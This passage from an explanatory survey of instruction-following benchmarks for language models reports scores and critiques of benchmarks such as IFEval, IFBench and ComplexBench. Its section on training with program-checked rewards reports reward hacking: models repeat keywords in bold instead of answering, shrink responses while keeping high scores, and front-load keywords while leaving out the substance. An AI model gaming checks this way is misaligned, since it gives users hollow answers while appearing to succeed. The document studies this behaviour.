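| OpenChat-V3.2 | 0.720 | 0.617 | 0.766 | 0.776 | 0.703 |
| Llama2-LinkSoul | 0.629 | 0.603 | 0.662 | 0.662 | 0.623 |
| WizardLM | 0.574 | 0.586 | 0.730 | 0.531 | 0.525 |
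| Llama2-chat-70B | 0.393 | 0.701 | 0.631 | 0.265 | 0.318 |
| BatGPT-sirius | 0.177 | 0.357 | 0.154 | 0.069 | 0.206 |

OpenChat-V3.2, with 13 billion parameters, was the best open model. BatGPT-sirius had the lowest score of all 34.

CELLO averages the task results within each of two groups, complex task descriptions and complex input, and then averages the two group scores to get the overall score. A keyword extraction sample therefore counts about seven times as much as a summarisation sample. If every sample counted equally, GPT-4's score would be about 0.85.

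The models differed less on count limits than on the other criteria, and He and colleagues conclude that the models have a similar grasp of numbers. The lenient formula could also explain the small differences, since a model that often exceeds the limit by a quarter still scores about 0.8. Llama2-chat-70B matched GPT-3.5-turbo on this criterion, although its overall score was half as high.

Llama2-chat-70B did badly mainly because of content. It scored 0.079 on summarisation, and the smaller Llama2-chat-7B scored 0.060. Llama2-LinkSoul, a version of Llama 2 7B trained further on Chinese text, scored 0.684. He and colleagues attribute the weakness of Llama2-chat-7B partly to poor comprehension of Chinese input. Keyword matching may have made the effect larger, because even a perfect English summary of a Chinese text will contain few of the Chinese keywords.

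This makes it hard to accept another of their conclusions, that understanding complex instructions does not depend on language. They base it on the English-oriented models, which as a group did about as well as the models trained from scratch on Chinese text. But the difference between the Llama 2 models suggests that a CELLO score can depend heavily on how well a model knows Chinese.

### Does CELLO separate models better?

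He et al. claim that CELLO gives "more discriminative results" than existing benchmarks. Their evidence is a chart of seven models' scores on CELLO and eight other benchmarks, including C-Eval, AGIEval and HumanEval. On exams about Chinese knowledge, some small models matched or beat GPT-3.5-turbo. On tests of reasoning and programming, the small models were hard to tell apart. On CELLO, GPT-3.5-turbo was clearly ahead, and the five smaller models ranged from 0.385 to 0.637.

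Much of that range comes from two Llama2-chat models, whose scores reflect their trouble with Chinese. The other three, Vicuna-V1.3-7B, ChatGLM2 and Baichuan-chat, scored 0.569, 0.616 and 0.637, a range of about 7 points. CELLO therefore separated the small models partly by how well they handle Chinese, not only by how well they follow instructions.

CELLO separated the strongest models less well than HumanEval did. GPT-4 led GPT-3.5-turbo by 2.8 points on CELLO, but in tests by Liu, Xia and colleagues it led ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, by 15 points on HumanEval. The claim about how well CELLO separates models is therefore true at most for some of the weaker models of 2023.

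Later models have exposed the problem more clearly. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) ran CELLO alongside six other benchmarks of instruction following. The table compares it with IFEval and with ComplexBench, which relies mostly on a model judge:

| Model | CELLO | IFEval | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.6 | 89.7 | 86.2 |
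| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.1 | 87.6 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.5 | 72.8 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 71.0 | 45.3 | 51.0 |

The highest and lowest scores are 8 points apart on CELLO, compared with 44 on IFEval and 35 on ComplexBench. The paper concludes that CELLO is "not discriminative enough" to show the benefits of reasoning.

On CELLO's question answering task, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 81.7 and DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with over 400 times as many parameters, scored 76.9. The score doesn't show whether R1 answered some questions worse or gave correct answers in words that were not on the list.

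All four models also scored below GPT-4's 82.2 from 2023, possibly because the keyword lists and the copying penalty keep even very good responses well below 100. If so, CELLO would stop distinguishing between strong models at around 80, and the remaining 20 points may not reflect real room for improvement.

### The same model at 76.5 and 19.15

CELLO's fixed rules should make its scores easy to reproduce. The benchmark's public code repository, *CELLO* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), contains the data, the tested models' responses and the scoring programs. Anyone can run the programs on the same responses and check the 2023 results.

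New runs have been less consistent. *RAIN-Merging* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used CELLO to test a method for combining a reasoning model with a model trained to follow instructions. It reports a score of 19.15 for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 76.5 in the 2025 tests, although both papers say they average the same four rule-based checks.

A difference this large is very unlikely to come from randomness in the model's responses. The two groups must have run the model, processed its responses, or scored them differently, but we can't tell how from their descriptions. Even with fixed scoring rules, two laboratories may prepare the responses differently.

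The 2026 scores also differ little between models of very different sizes. Qwen2.5 scored 19.04 with 1.5 billion parameters, 20.13 with 14 billion and 18.59 with 32 billion. Huang, Liu and colleagues found that the same three models scored 36.8, 79.9 and 78.6 on IFEval.

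## Constraints that a program can check

CELLO's programs search for keywords, which are an imperfect sign that a response has the right content. IFEval, a benchmark from Google, avoids this weakness by scoring only requirements that a short program can check directly, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues) introduced it in November 2023.

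### IFEval's 25 types of constraint

IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints. The 25 types of constraint fall into nine groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Keywords | Use a given word a certain number of times |
| Language | Write the whole response in one language |
| Length | Write at least, around or at most a certain number of words |
| Content | Add a postscript |
| Format | Use exactly five bullet points |
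| Combination | Give two different responses, separated by six asterisks |
| Letter case | Use only lowercase letters |
| Start and end | Finish with an exact phrase |
| Punctuation | Use no commas |

Zhou and colleagues built the prompts by adding randomly chosen constraints to simple requests. They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and to vary the phrasing. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

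A program can check "write more than 400 words" by counting the words in the response. It can't check "write warmly" this way because no property of the text reliably corresponds to warmth. A program could look for "dear", "thank you" and exclamation marks, but these may all appear in a curt letter and be missing from a warm one. Zhou and colleagues give "write with a funny tone" as an example of an instruction whose standard is unclear.

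An IFEval prompt may include requests that a program can't check, but they don't affect the score. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and tells the model to include a name, a location and a year in fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the word limit, so the answer "I don't know" would pass.

### One response, four scores

Suppose a user asks for a notice about the water repairs with exactly three bullet points, no commas and the closing phrase "Thank you for your patience." The model writes:

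> Sure, here is the notice:
>
> * The water will be off on Tuesday.
> * The repairs will last from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m.
> * Please fill a jug before then.
>
> Thank you for your patience.

Strict checking takes the response as it is. The bullet points and the ending pass, but the comma after "Sure" breaks the third constraint.

Loose checking ignores some harmless additions. It tests eight versions of the response, with and without its first line, its last line and the asterisks that mark bold text or bullet points. A constraint passes if any version meets it. Here, removing the first line also removes the comma, so all three constraints pass.

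| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-level accuracy | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Prompt-level accuracy | 0/1 | 1/1 |

IFEval uses "instruction" to mean a single constraint, so its instruction-level accuracy is the constraint-level pass rate. Its prompt-level accuracy is the task-level pass rate.

Loose checking can also accept real violations. An 85-word notice would pass an 80-word limit if its last line had at least five words. Because the program checks each constraint separately, the notice could pass the word limit with its last line removed and the closing-phrase check with that line kept, even if no single version meets both constraints. Zhou and colleagues recommend the loose score only as a complement to the strict one.

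In 2023, GPT-4's prompt-level accuracy on IFEval was 76.9% with strict checking and 79.3% with loose checking. Its instruction-level accuracy was 83.6% and 85.4%. The prompt-level scores are only 6 to 7 points lower, partly because the prompts have so few constraints. IFEval therefore doesn't provide the long instructions with many constraints that He, Zeng and colleagues found missing in their 2023 comparison.

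Papers differ in how they report these four scores. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports the average of all four, while the technical reports on DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 use strict prompt-level accuracy. For GPT-4, the average would be 81.3%, 4.4 points above the strict prompt-level score.

### Composed constraints, more turns and more languages

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COLLIE*, built harder constraints by combining simple ones. Their grammar has two basic elements, the number of units in a text (such as letters, words or sentences) and what stands at a certain position. One instruction asks for a sentence that satisfies

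number of words = 10 **and** word 3 = "soft" **and** word 7 = "beach" **and** word 10 = "math"

COLLIE has 2,080 test cases based on 13 such patterns. The numbers and words in each test case come from Wikipedia, news articles and Project Gutenberg books, so each has at least one natural solution. GPT-4 met the constraints in 50.9% of cases. It always succeeded when a sentence had to begin with a given word, but only 40% to 60% of the time when the sentence had to end with a given word.

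If the formula doesn't match the wording of the instruction, the check will be exact but wrong. In COLLIE's list of patterns, one example requires words of "less than six characters", while the formula beside it allows six. This may be a slip in the list, but a program using that formula would pass a response that breaks the instruction.

*Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends IFEval to three-turn conversations and translates the English prompts into seven other languages, for a total of 4,501 conversations. All 14 models tested failed more often with each turn. The average accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.7% in the first turn to 70.7% in the third, so its failure rate more than doubled.

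Models also made more errors in Hindi, Russian and Chinese than in languages with Latin script. He, Jin and colleagues suggest that this may reflect limits in the models' multilingual abilities. The constraints are also harder to carry over to some of these languages. Hindi and Chinese have no capital letters, and word limits need a different counting rule in Chinese because it doesn't put spaces between words.

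### IFBench and the evidence of overfitting

By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues suspected that models had overfitted to IFEval, learning its 25 types of constraint rather than a general ability to follow constraints. To test this, they built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint.

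IFBench's constraints include using a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, writing only words with a prime number of letters, and starting each sentence with the last word of the previous one. Pyatkin and colleagues attached most of these constraints to real, unreleased user requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Annotators checked that each constraint was compatible with its request. The researchers also wrote 29 types of constraint for training, called IFTrain, which they meant to keep distinct from those in the test.

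Leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues interpret the drop from IFEval scores as overfitting, since both benchmarks use the same task and scoring method. But they also deliberately chose challenging constraints for IFBench. Starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet is harder than leaving out commas, even for a model that has practised neither, so the drop alone is weak evidence of overfitting.

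Their training experiments are more convincing. In one, they trained Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on constraints with different numbers from those in the test. For example, they trained it on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20. The model consistently scored lower on IFEval than when they trained it on the test's own range or a wider one.

In another experiment, they trained the model on IFTrain plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's constraint types. Adding all 25 gave the highest IFEval score, but the number of added types had less effect on the IFBench score. Training a model on IFEval's constraints can therefore improve its IFEval score without improving its performance on new constraints as much.

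Some of the ability does carry over to kinds of constraint the model wasn't trained on. Leaving all letter-case constraints or all format constraints out of training barely lowered the model's IFEval score, although leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered it more.

These experiments show how overfitting can happen, but not how much of GPT-4.1's or Claude's IFEval score comes from it. At least one developer trained on IFEval's constraint types. According to Pyatkin and colleagues, the technical report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B model describes combining synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's list.

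### Training on program-checked rewards

A program that can score a constraint can also supply the reward for training, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In Pyatkin and colleagues' version, a model writes 16 responses to the same prompt, and programs give each response points for the constraints it meets. The training algorithm then makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

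Models improved most when trained on prompts with up to five or six constraints, even though IFBench's prompts have no more than two.

The method raised Qwen2.5-7B's IFBench score from 31.3% to 45.9%, and that of OLMo 2, another open model, from 16.7% to 44.6%. IFTrain and IFBench overlap slightly, since both include placing a keyword at a given position in a given sentence. But most of IFBench's constraint types are absent from IFTrain, so much of these gains probably comes from skills that carry over to new constraints.

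The results for Tülu 3 8B also show a cost. The last column is for a version of the training that combines the program's checks with a rating of overall quality:

| Test | Before training | Program checks only | Checks and quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general helpfulness) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 84.3 | 83.2 | Not given |
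| MMLU (exam questions) | 68.7 | 66.4 | Not given |

Training on the checks alone lowered the AlpacaEval score by more than a third, while arithmetic and exam scores changed little. In one extreme case, the prompt asked what discount would maximise a flower shop's profit and required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections and several keywords, including "shoulder" and "interview". The model kept repeating the keywords in bold instead of working out the discount.

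Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how well responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts answered the request with its constraints removed, and the responses from before training got higher ratings. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word will be a worse recipe whichever model writes it. The drop in the model's AlpacaEval score is better evidence that the model itself had changed, because AlpacaEval tests general helpfulness.

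To limit the damage, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model, which is trained to rate the quality of responses. If a response earned any points from the checks, it gained 1 more point when its rating was above 7 and lost half a point otherwise. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score. They describe the resulting instruction-following scores as only slightly lower, but the IFBench score fell from 44.6% to 30%, which erased about three quarters of the gain from training.

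Two later papers found similar shortcuts. *LIFT* reports that when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on IFTrain, its median response fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and 18 after 390. By then, 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 out of a possible 1. When one prompt combined an equation problem with a constraint to nest quotation marks three levels deep, the model earned the full reward with a string of numbers and quotation marks. With *LIFT*'s own training set, median length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no response under 30 words scored 0.8 or higher.

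*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes responses that put the required keywords in the first few lines and leave out the substance. It also reports that training on constraints severely reduced the ability of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, to find correct solutions. Tülu's arithmetic score had hardly changed, so the harm to other skills seems to depend on the model and the method of measurement.

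Yoon and colleagues, who found the "No. 0 1 2 3 4" response, also compared several existing models. All of them did well on requests without constraints. When constraints were added to the same requests, quality tended to fall further in the models that met more of them. This is only a correlation, but it fits the before-and-after results for Tülu.

### Ten versions of each prompt

A model that passes an IFEval prompt may still fail a slightly different one. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, built IFEval++ to measure this. It turns each of IFEval's 541 prompts into a group of ten, made up of the original and nine variants, three of each kind below:

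| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | Write a blog post about sleeping well, with at least 400 words |
| Rephrased | Write a blog-style article on the best strategies for sleeping well; it should be at least 400 words long |
| Added constraint | Write the same post with at least 400 words, and put a blank line between paragraphs |
| Changed constraint or task | Write the same post with around 450 words |

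The program doesn't check the added constraint, which is there only as a distraction. If the original has no number to adjust, as with a requirement to use JSON, the variant changes the task instead.

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models with strict checking. A model gets credit for a group only if it passes all ten prompts:

| Model | IFEval | All ten versions | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
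| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3% | 61.6% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

The ranking also changes. Among the 26 open models, Gemma 3 27B is 17th on IFEval but 7th when models must pass all ten versions.

Much of the drop comes from the stricter rule, under which a single failure loses the whole group. A model with a 95.9% chance of passing each of ten unrelated prompts would pass all ten only 66% of the time (0.959¹⁰). GPT-5 did better because its failures were concentrated in certain groups. Its score of 78.4% is compatible with an average accuracy of about 80% to 98% over all the prompts, depending on how many it failed in each lost group. The result shows that GPT-5 fails at least one of ten similar versions for about a fifth of the requests, not that rewording makes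 it much less accurate on average.

GPT-5 also showed little sign of having memorised IFEval's exact wording. It passed the original and all three rephrased versions in 90.4% of groups, compared with 88.7% when constraints or tasks were changed and 86.5% when constraints were added. Rephrasing would probably have lowered its score more if it had relied on remembering the wording.

Weaker models can be sensitive to very small changes in a constraint. In a preliminary experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 IFEval prompts with word limits and varied the limit from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made Qwen3-8B fail many prompts it had passed.

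### Scores in 2026

GPT-5 scored 95.9% on IFEval, which leaves little room for improvement, and flawed prompts may account for some of the remaining failures. Dong and colleagues corrected several faulty or ambiguous original prompts before running their tests. COLLIE is even closer to saturation. GPT-5 scored 99.0% on it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), and the much smaller GPT-5 nano scored 96.9%.

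Scores on IFBench can still rise. In November 2026, the *IFBench Benchmark* results page from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, listed xAI's Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%. An earlier Grok model and the Chinese model MiniMax-M3 followed with 82.9% each. With 300 prompts, the standard error at these scores is about 2 points, so the order of the three models means little.

The rise from below 50% in about 16 months may reflect better general ability, training on similar constraints, or both. Pyatkin and colleagues published IFBench's constraints and checking programs in 2025. Developers can now train on them, so a high score no longer shows that a model can follow constraints it has never seen. Later benchmarks such as *ComplexIF* (2026), which combines several turns with several constraints, still refer to IFBench.

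Artificial Analysis reports IFBench under additional evaluations and doesn't include it in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. Version 5.0 of the index, described in the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, combines nine other tests, mostly of office work, programming and science.

### Exact checks of unusual requests

These benchmarks can be scored exactly, inexpensively and repeatably, but they test constraints that users may seldom state. One prompt shown in Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* is a multiple-choice question about air pollution in a rural area at night, with a requirement to include ten palindromes. Another asks for a mathematical proof with twice as many statements as questions. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints can seem "unnatural or contrived", and that many constraints users do state are not easy to check.

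Even an exact check can be wrong. Another prompt in the Stanford collection requires quotation marks nested at least three levels deep. The response nests them no more than two deep, but the collection marks it as correct. The program may have counted the apostrophes in words such as "one's" as single quotation marks.

OpenAI's results suggest that models that handle such constraints well don't always meet developers' needs. The table, from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, compares three public benchmarks with the hard prompts in an internal test that OpenAI based on developers' real uses and feedback. That test covers requirements such as "Don't ask the user to contact support" and asking for a user's name before their email address.

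| Model | COLLIE | IFEval | Multi-IF | Internal test (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8% | 87.4% | 70.8% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4.5 | 72.3% | 88.2% | 70.8% | 54.0% |
| o3-mini | 98.7% | 93.9% | 79.5% | 50.0% |

The reasoning model o3-mini leads GPT-4.1 by 33 points on COLLIE but by only 1 point on OpenAI's internal test, where GPT-4.5 beats both. GPT-5 scored 99.0% on COLLIE but 64.0% on the internal test. The internal test clearly measures something that COLLIE does not, but outsiders can't check how well it represents developers' needs because OpenAI hasn't published it.

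Program checks can also cover more practical constraints. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes a company's efforts to build its own language model, calls the prompts in IFEval and IFBench unrepresentative of those the company's systems receive. The paper's own benchmark uses 1,000 prompts from the company's traffic and checks the responses with about 1,800 programs. Many of these programs test details of JSON output, such as whether every required field is present and holds the right type of value. Only about a third of the sampled requests passed the process for creating and validating such programs.

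When a constraint does matter to the user, the program that scores responses can also help improve them. Dong and colleagues had models write several responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as passed if the checker found at least one that met the constraints. On IFEval++, the small model Qwen3-4B with three attempts per prompt outperformed Llama 3.3 70B with one. A developer who needs valid JSON can use this method with little extra work, but a building manager who wants a friendly notice would still have to read the drafts.

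## Lists of requirements marked by a language model

Checklist benchmarks have a language model answer a yes-or-no question about each requirement, so they can score requirements that no program can check, such as a friendly tone. This has become the usual way to score complex instructions, and in 2026 several research groups tested how often the models' answers are right.

### From an instruction to a score

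Someone first has to split the instruction into questions. The water notice has four constraints, which become four questions about its length, bullet points, hours and tone. A fifth question can cover whether the notice tells residents that the water will be off. The judge receives the instruction, the response and the questions, and a formula combines the judge's answers into a score.

Suppose a model writes a warm, bulleted notice with the right hours but uses 95 words. An accurate judge answers "no" to the question about length and "yes" to the other four. The constraint-level pass rate is 80%, and the task-level pass rate is zero.

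The constraint-level score depends on how the list splits the instruction. If the question about the hours becomes three questions about the day, the start and the end of the repairs, the same notice meets six of seven requirements and scores 86%. The task-level score is zero with either list, but the judge's mistakes affect it more, because one wrong "no" fails a notice that meets every requirement.

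### InFoBench and the ratio of requirements met

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 instructions and 2,250 yes-or-no questions. The instructions in the easy half come from an earlier dataset and average 18 words and 2.7 questions each. Subject experts wrote the hard half, where the averages are 59 words and 6.3 questions, and a second expert checked each instruction and its questions.

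One hard instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from different customers, five positive and five negative. Each review has to begin with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and a two-sentence summary has to follow the last one. The list has eight questions, including whether each review is one sentence long. If even one review has two sentences, the answer is "no".

The benchmark's metric is the decomposed requirements following ratio:

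DRFR = (number of "yes" answers) / (number of questions)

Both numbers are totals over the whole benchmark, so the score is a constraint-level pass rate in which instructions with longer lists count more. The hard half contains 1,560 of the 2,250 questions and accounts for 69% of the score. One mistake can also lose points on several related questions in the same list. In the hotel example, three of the eight questions concern the summary, so a model that omits it loses three points, while a model that writes two sentences in all ten reviews loses only one.

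To find out whether the questions make grading more consistent, Qin, Song and colleagues had three experts grade five models' responses to 50 instructions. The experts first rated each response from 1 to 5 and then answered the yes-or-no questions. The researchers converted both sets of results into comparisons between pairs of models and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.28 for the ratings and 0.53 for the questions. Some of the improvement may come from the experts having already read the responses once before answering the questions.

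The researchers then compared cheaper graders with the experts' majority answers. GPT-4, given the questions one after another in the same conversation, matched 89% of the answers, and crowd workers matched 84%. GPT-4 cost $19 and took an hour, while the experts cost $1,416 and took 24 hours.

With GPT-4 as the judge, a newer version of GPT-4 scored highest in early 2024, at 89.4%, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo at 86.7% and Claude 2.1 at 86.4%. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, came last at 78.4%. The 0.3-point gap between second and third place is tiny compared with the 11% of questions on which the judge and the experts disagreed. All six models did best on content and style and worst on numbers and on linguistic requirements, such as grammar or dialect.

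### ComplexBench: And, Chain and Selection

InFoBench counts every question separately, even when one requirement makes sense only if the model has met another. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, argue that this can distort the score. Their benchmark, ComplexBench, has 1,150 instructions and 5,306 questions, and it combines requirements in three ways:

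- **And:** All requirements apply at once, as in a summary in bullet points with at most 100 words.
- **Chain:** The model has to complete tasks in order, such as giving the year the *Mona Lisa* was painted, then the background, then its impact.
- **Selection:** A condition decides what the model should do, such as describing a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't.

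An instruction can also nest these structures, for example by putting a Chain inside one branch of a Selection. Wen, Ke and colleagues examined 300 everyday and 300 professional instructions from a large chat service. The everyday ones had fairly simple structures, but the professional ones also included Selection and nesting.

In a Chain, the questions about each task depend on the answers about the task before it. If an earlier answer is "no", the later ones count as "no" too, whatever the judge decided about them. With "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the rule is

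counted answer = judge's answer × all the answers it depends on

To illustrate the rule, suppose a Chain based on the water repairs reads, "List the day and hours given in the plumber's email. Then use them to write a notice of at most 80 words. Then translate the notice into Spanish." The model gets the day and hours right but writes a 95-word notice and translates it faithfully.

| Task | Question | Judge's answer | Counted answer |
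|---|---|---|---|
| List | Are the day and hours correct? | Yes | Yes |
| Notice | Does it have at most 80 words? | No | No |
| Notice | Does it give the day and hours? | Yes | Yes |
| Translation | Is it in Spanish? | Yes | No |
| Translation | Does it match the notice? | Yes | No |

ComplexBench's rule gives a score of 2/5, or 40%, where a simple ratio would give 4/5, or 80%. If the list had contained the wrong hours, both later tasks would also have counted as failed, and the score would have been zero.

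Withholding credit makes sense when the hours are wrong, because both the notice and its translation would misinform residents. It makes less sense here, where the notice is 15 words too long but a Spanish-speaking resident can still use the translation, yet the rule treats both failures alike. The rule also magnifies the judge's errors, because one wrong "no" at the start of a Chain cancels all the credit after it.

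Even so, the rule brought the scores closer to human opinion. People compared 500 pairs of responses, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. ComplexBench's scores matched their choices 61.4% of the time with the rule and 57.4% without it. When the same judge, GPT-4, simply rated each response from 1 to 10, its ratings matched people's choices 51.2% of the time.

For a Selection, the questions about a branch depend on whether the model chose the right branch. In the two-branch instructions the annotators wrote, the first branch was correct about 70% of the time, so a model could have scored higher by favouring it. Wen, Ke and colleagues added versions with different conditions so that the correct branch appears equally often in each position.

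A stricter test checks whether models follow the condition itself. A model gets credit only if it meets every requirement in all versions of an instruction, such as one about the *Mona Lisa* and one about a painting of a horse. When the instructions had nested conditions, GPT-4 succeeded on only 14.9% of these groups of versions.

GPT-4 had the highest overall score in the 2024 results, at 80.0%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 78.8%. GPT-4 scored 88.1% for And, 76.6% for Chain, 76.5% for Selection and 67.5% for instructions with both Chain and Selection. These differences overstate how much harder the complex structures are, because the scoring rule deducts extra points only where answers depend on each other. DeepSeek R1 scored 86.2% on ComplexBench in the 2025 tests that also ran CELLO.

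When Wen, Ke and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the parts of each instruction in separate turns, its overall score fell from 68.2% to 65.2%. They suggest that errors built up over the conversation.

### Levels, priorities and conversations

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) varies the number of requirements by starting with a simple request and adding one constraint at each of five levels. For example, "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for five Chinese films, and then for five Chinese films released before 1990. GPT-4 met every constraint in 84.7% of instructions at the first level and 61.9% at the fifth. The share of individual constraints it met fell less, from 84.7% to 72.3%. A third metric counts how many consecutive levels a model passes, starting from the first, and GPT-4 averaged 3.3.

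CFBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, distinguishes between more and less important requirements. In the water notice, the hours would be a high priority and the bullet points a low one, because residents need the hours but can manage without bullet points. A plain constraint-level pass rate gives both the same weight.

MultiChallenge, by Deshpande and colleagues, tests requirements in 273 conversations of several turns, using checklists written by people. Llama 4 Maverick, a large open model from Meta, scored only 37.4% on it in 2025 tests, but 89.9% on IFEval.

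### AdvancedIF's human-written lists

Many checklist benchmarks use language models to write either the instructions or the questions. For AdvancedIF, a benchmark from Meta, people wrote both. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, divide its 1,645 conversations into three groups:

| Group | Conversations | Average turns | Average questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex single request | 402 | 1.0 | 7.4 |
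| Requirements carried over from earlier turns | 736 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Requirements in a system prompt | 507 | 11.2 | 9.8 |

A system prompt is a set of instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation with the user begins. In all three groups, the judge grades only the last response.

In AdvancedIF, the same person wrote a conversation's final instruction and its checklist, which reduces the risk that the checklist's questions don't match what the writer wanted. Other people then reviewed the checklist. The writers tried their instructions on a language model, and the benchmark includes only those that the model failed to follow fully. Its scores therefore measure how well models follow deliberately hard instructions, and are not success rates for ordinary requests.

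OpenAI's o3-mini answers each question, and a response passes only if every answer is "yes". In one example from the paper, a user wanted five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered from shortest to longest. The list of requirements covers the number of hikes, their order, the length of the descriptions, the format of the times and the replacement of two trails from the previous turn, among other things. The response met six of the seven requirements, but its headings were bold without also being italic and underlined, so it would score zero under AdvancedIF's rule.

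The newest published scores are from November 2025, before the current generation of models:

| Model | Single request | Earlier turns | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 73.9% | 72.8% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 73.3% | 67.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 67.1% | 59.5% | 68.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9% | 61.8% | 53.8% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.1% | 57.1% | 59.4% | 62.9% |

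He, Li and colleagues conclude that these models still fall far short of ideal instruction following. Part of the shortfall may come from the judge. If it wrongly answered "no" to 3% of the requirements that a response meets, and these errors were independent, a model that followed every instruction perfectly would score only about 79% on lists of the average lengths, close to GPT-5's result. Missed violations would raise scores instead. The paper reports the judge's agreement with human labels only as an F1 score of 0.723, which doesn't show which kind of error is more common.

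### MCJudgeBench: yes, partial or no

To test a judge, researchers need responses that people have already marked correctly. For MCJudgeBench, Lee and colleagues took 141 instructions, with 653 constraints in total, from InFoBench and ComplexBench. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the responses, and human annotators labelled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no" for whether the response met it. Three annotators independently labelled a tenth of the instructions in each difficulty group and agreed very closely (Fleiss' kappa 0.88).

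The labels were "yes" for 555 constraints, "no" for 65 and "partial" for 33. A judge that ignored the response and always answered "yes" would be right 85.0% of the time, and most of the real judges were less accurate. The table shows five of them, plus an always-"yes" row calculated from the label counts. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so it gives the rare ones as much weight as "yes". The last column shows how often a verdict changed when the response was reworded.

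| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 85.8% | 0.598 | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85.3% | 0.529 | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 82.8% | 0.637 | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 80.9% | 0.616 | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0% | 0.441 | 4.5% |
| Always "yes" | 85.0% | 0.306 | 0% |

Lee and colleagues tested 11 combinations of judge and reasoning setting, and only three were more accurate than answering "yes" every time. The judges were still useful because they found some of the failures, as their higher macro-F1 scores show. But the main reason for using a judge is to find violations, and a judge can be over 80% accurate and still do that poorly.

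The judges did worst on constraints whose correct label was "partial". They labelled these "yes" more often than "partial", giving full credit for incomplete work. The exact error rates are uncertain because there were only 33 such constraints, and all the responses came from the same small model.

For the rewording test, a language model paraphrased the responses or rearranged their parts. Annotators kept the 201 of 282 new versions in which every constraint still deserved the same label. Across all the judges, between 3.6% and 7.5% of verdicts changed, which was usually less than when the judge's own prompt was reworded. The new versions corrected errors in the verdicts about as often as they introduced them.

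Most judges gave their least stable verdicts on instructions with only two constraints, rather than on longer lists. Lee and colleagues suggest that a longer list may divide the work into clearer questions, while a short one can leave the line between "yes" and "partial" vague.

### IF-RewardBench: ranking several responses

Developers also use judges in training, where a judge ranks several responses to the same instruction so that the model can learn from the better ones. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges do this, using 842 instructions and 6,011 responses. Each instruction has about seven responses, all written by the same model to limit the effect of style on the ranking.

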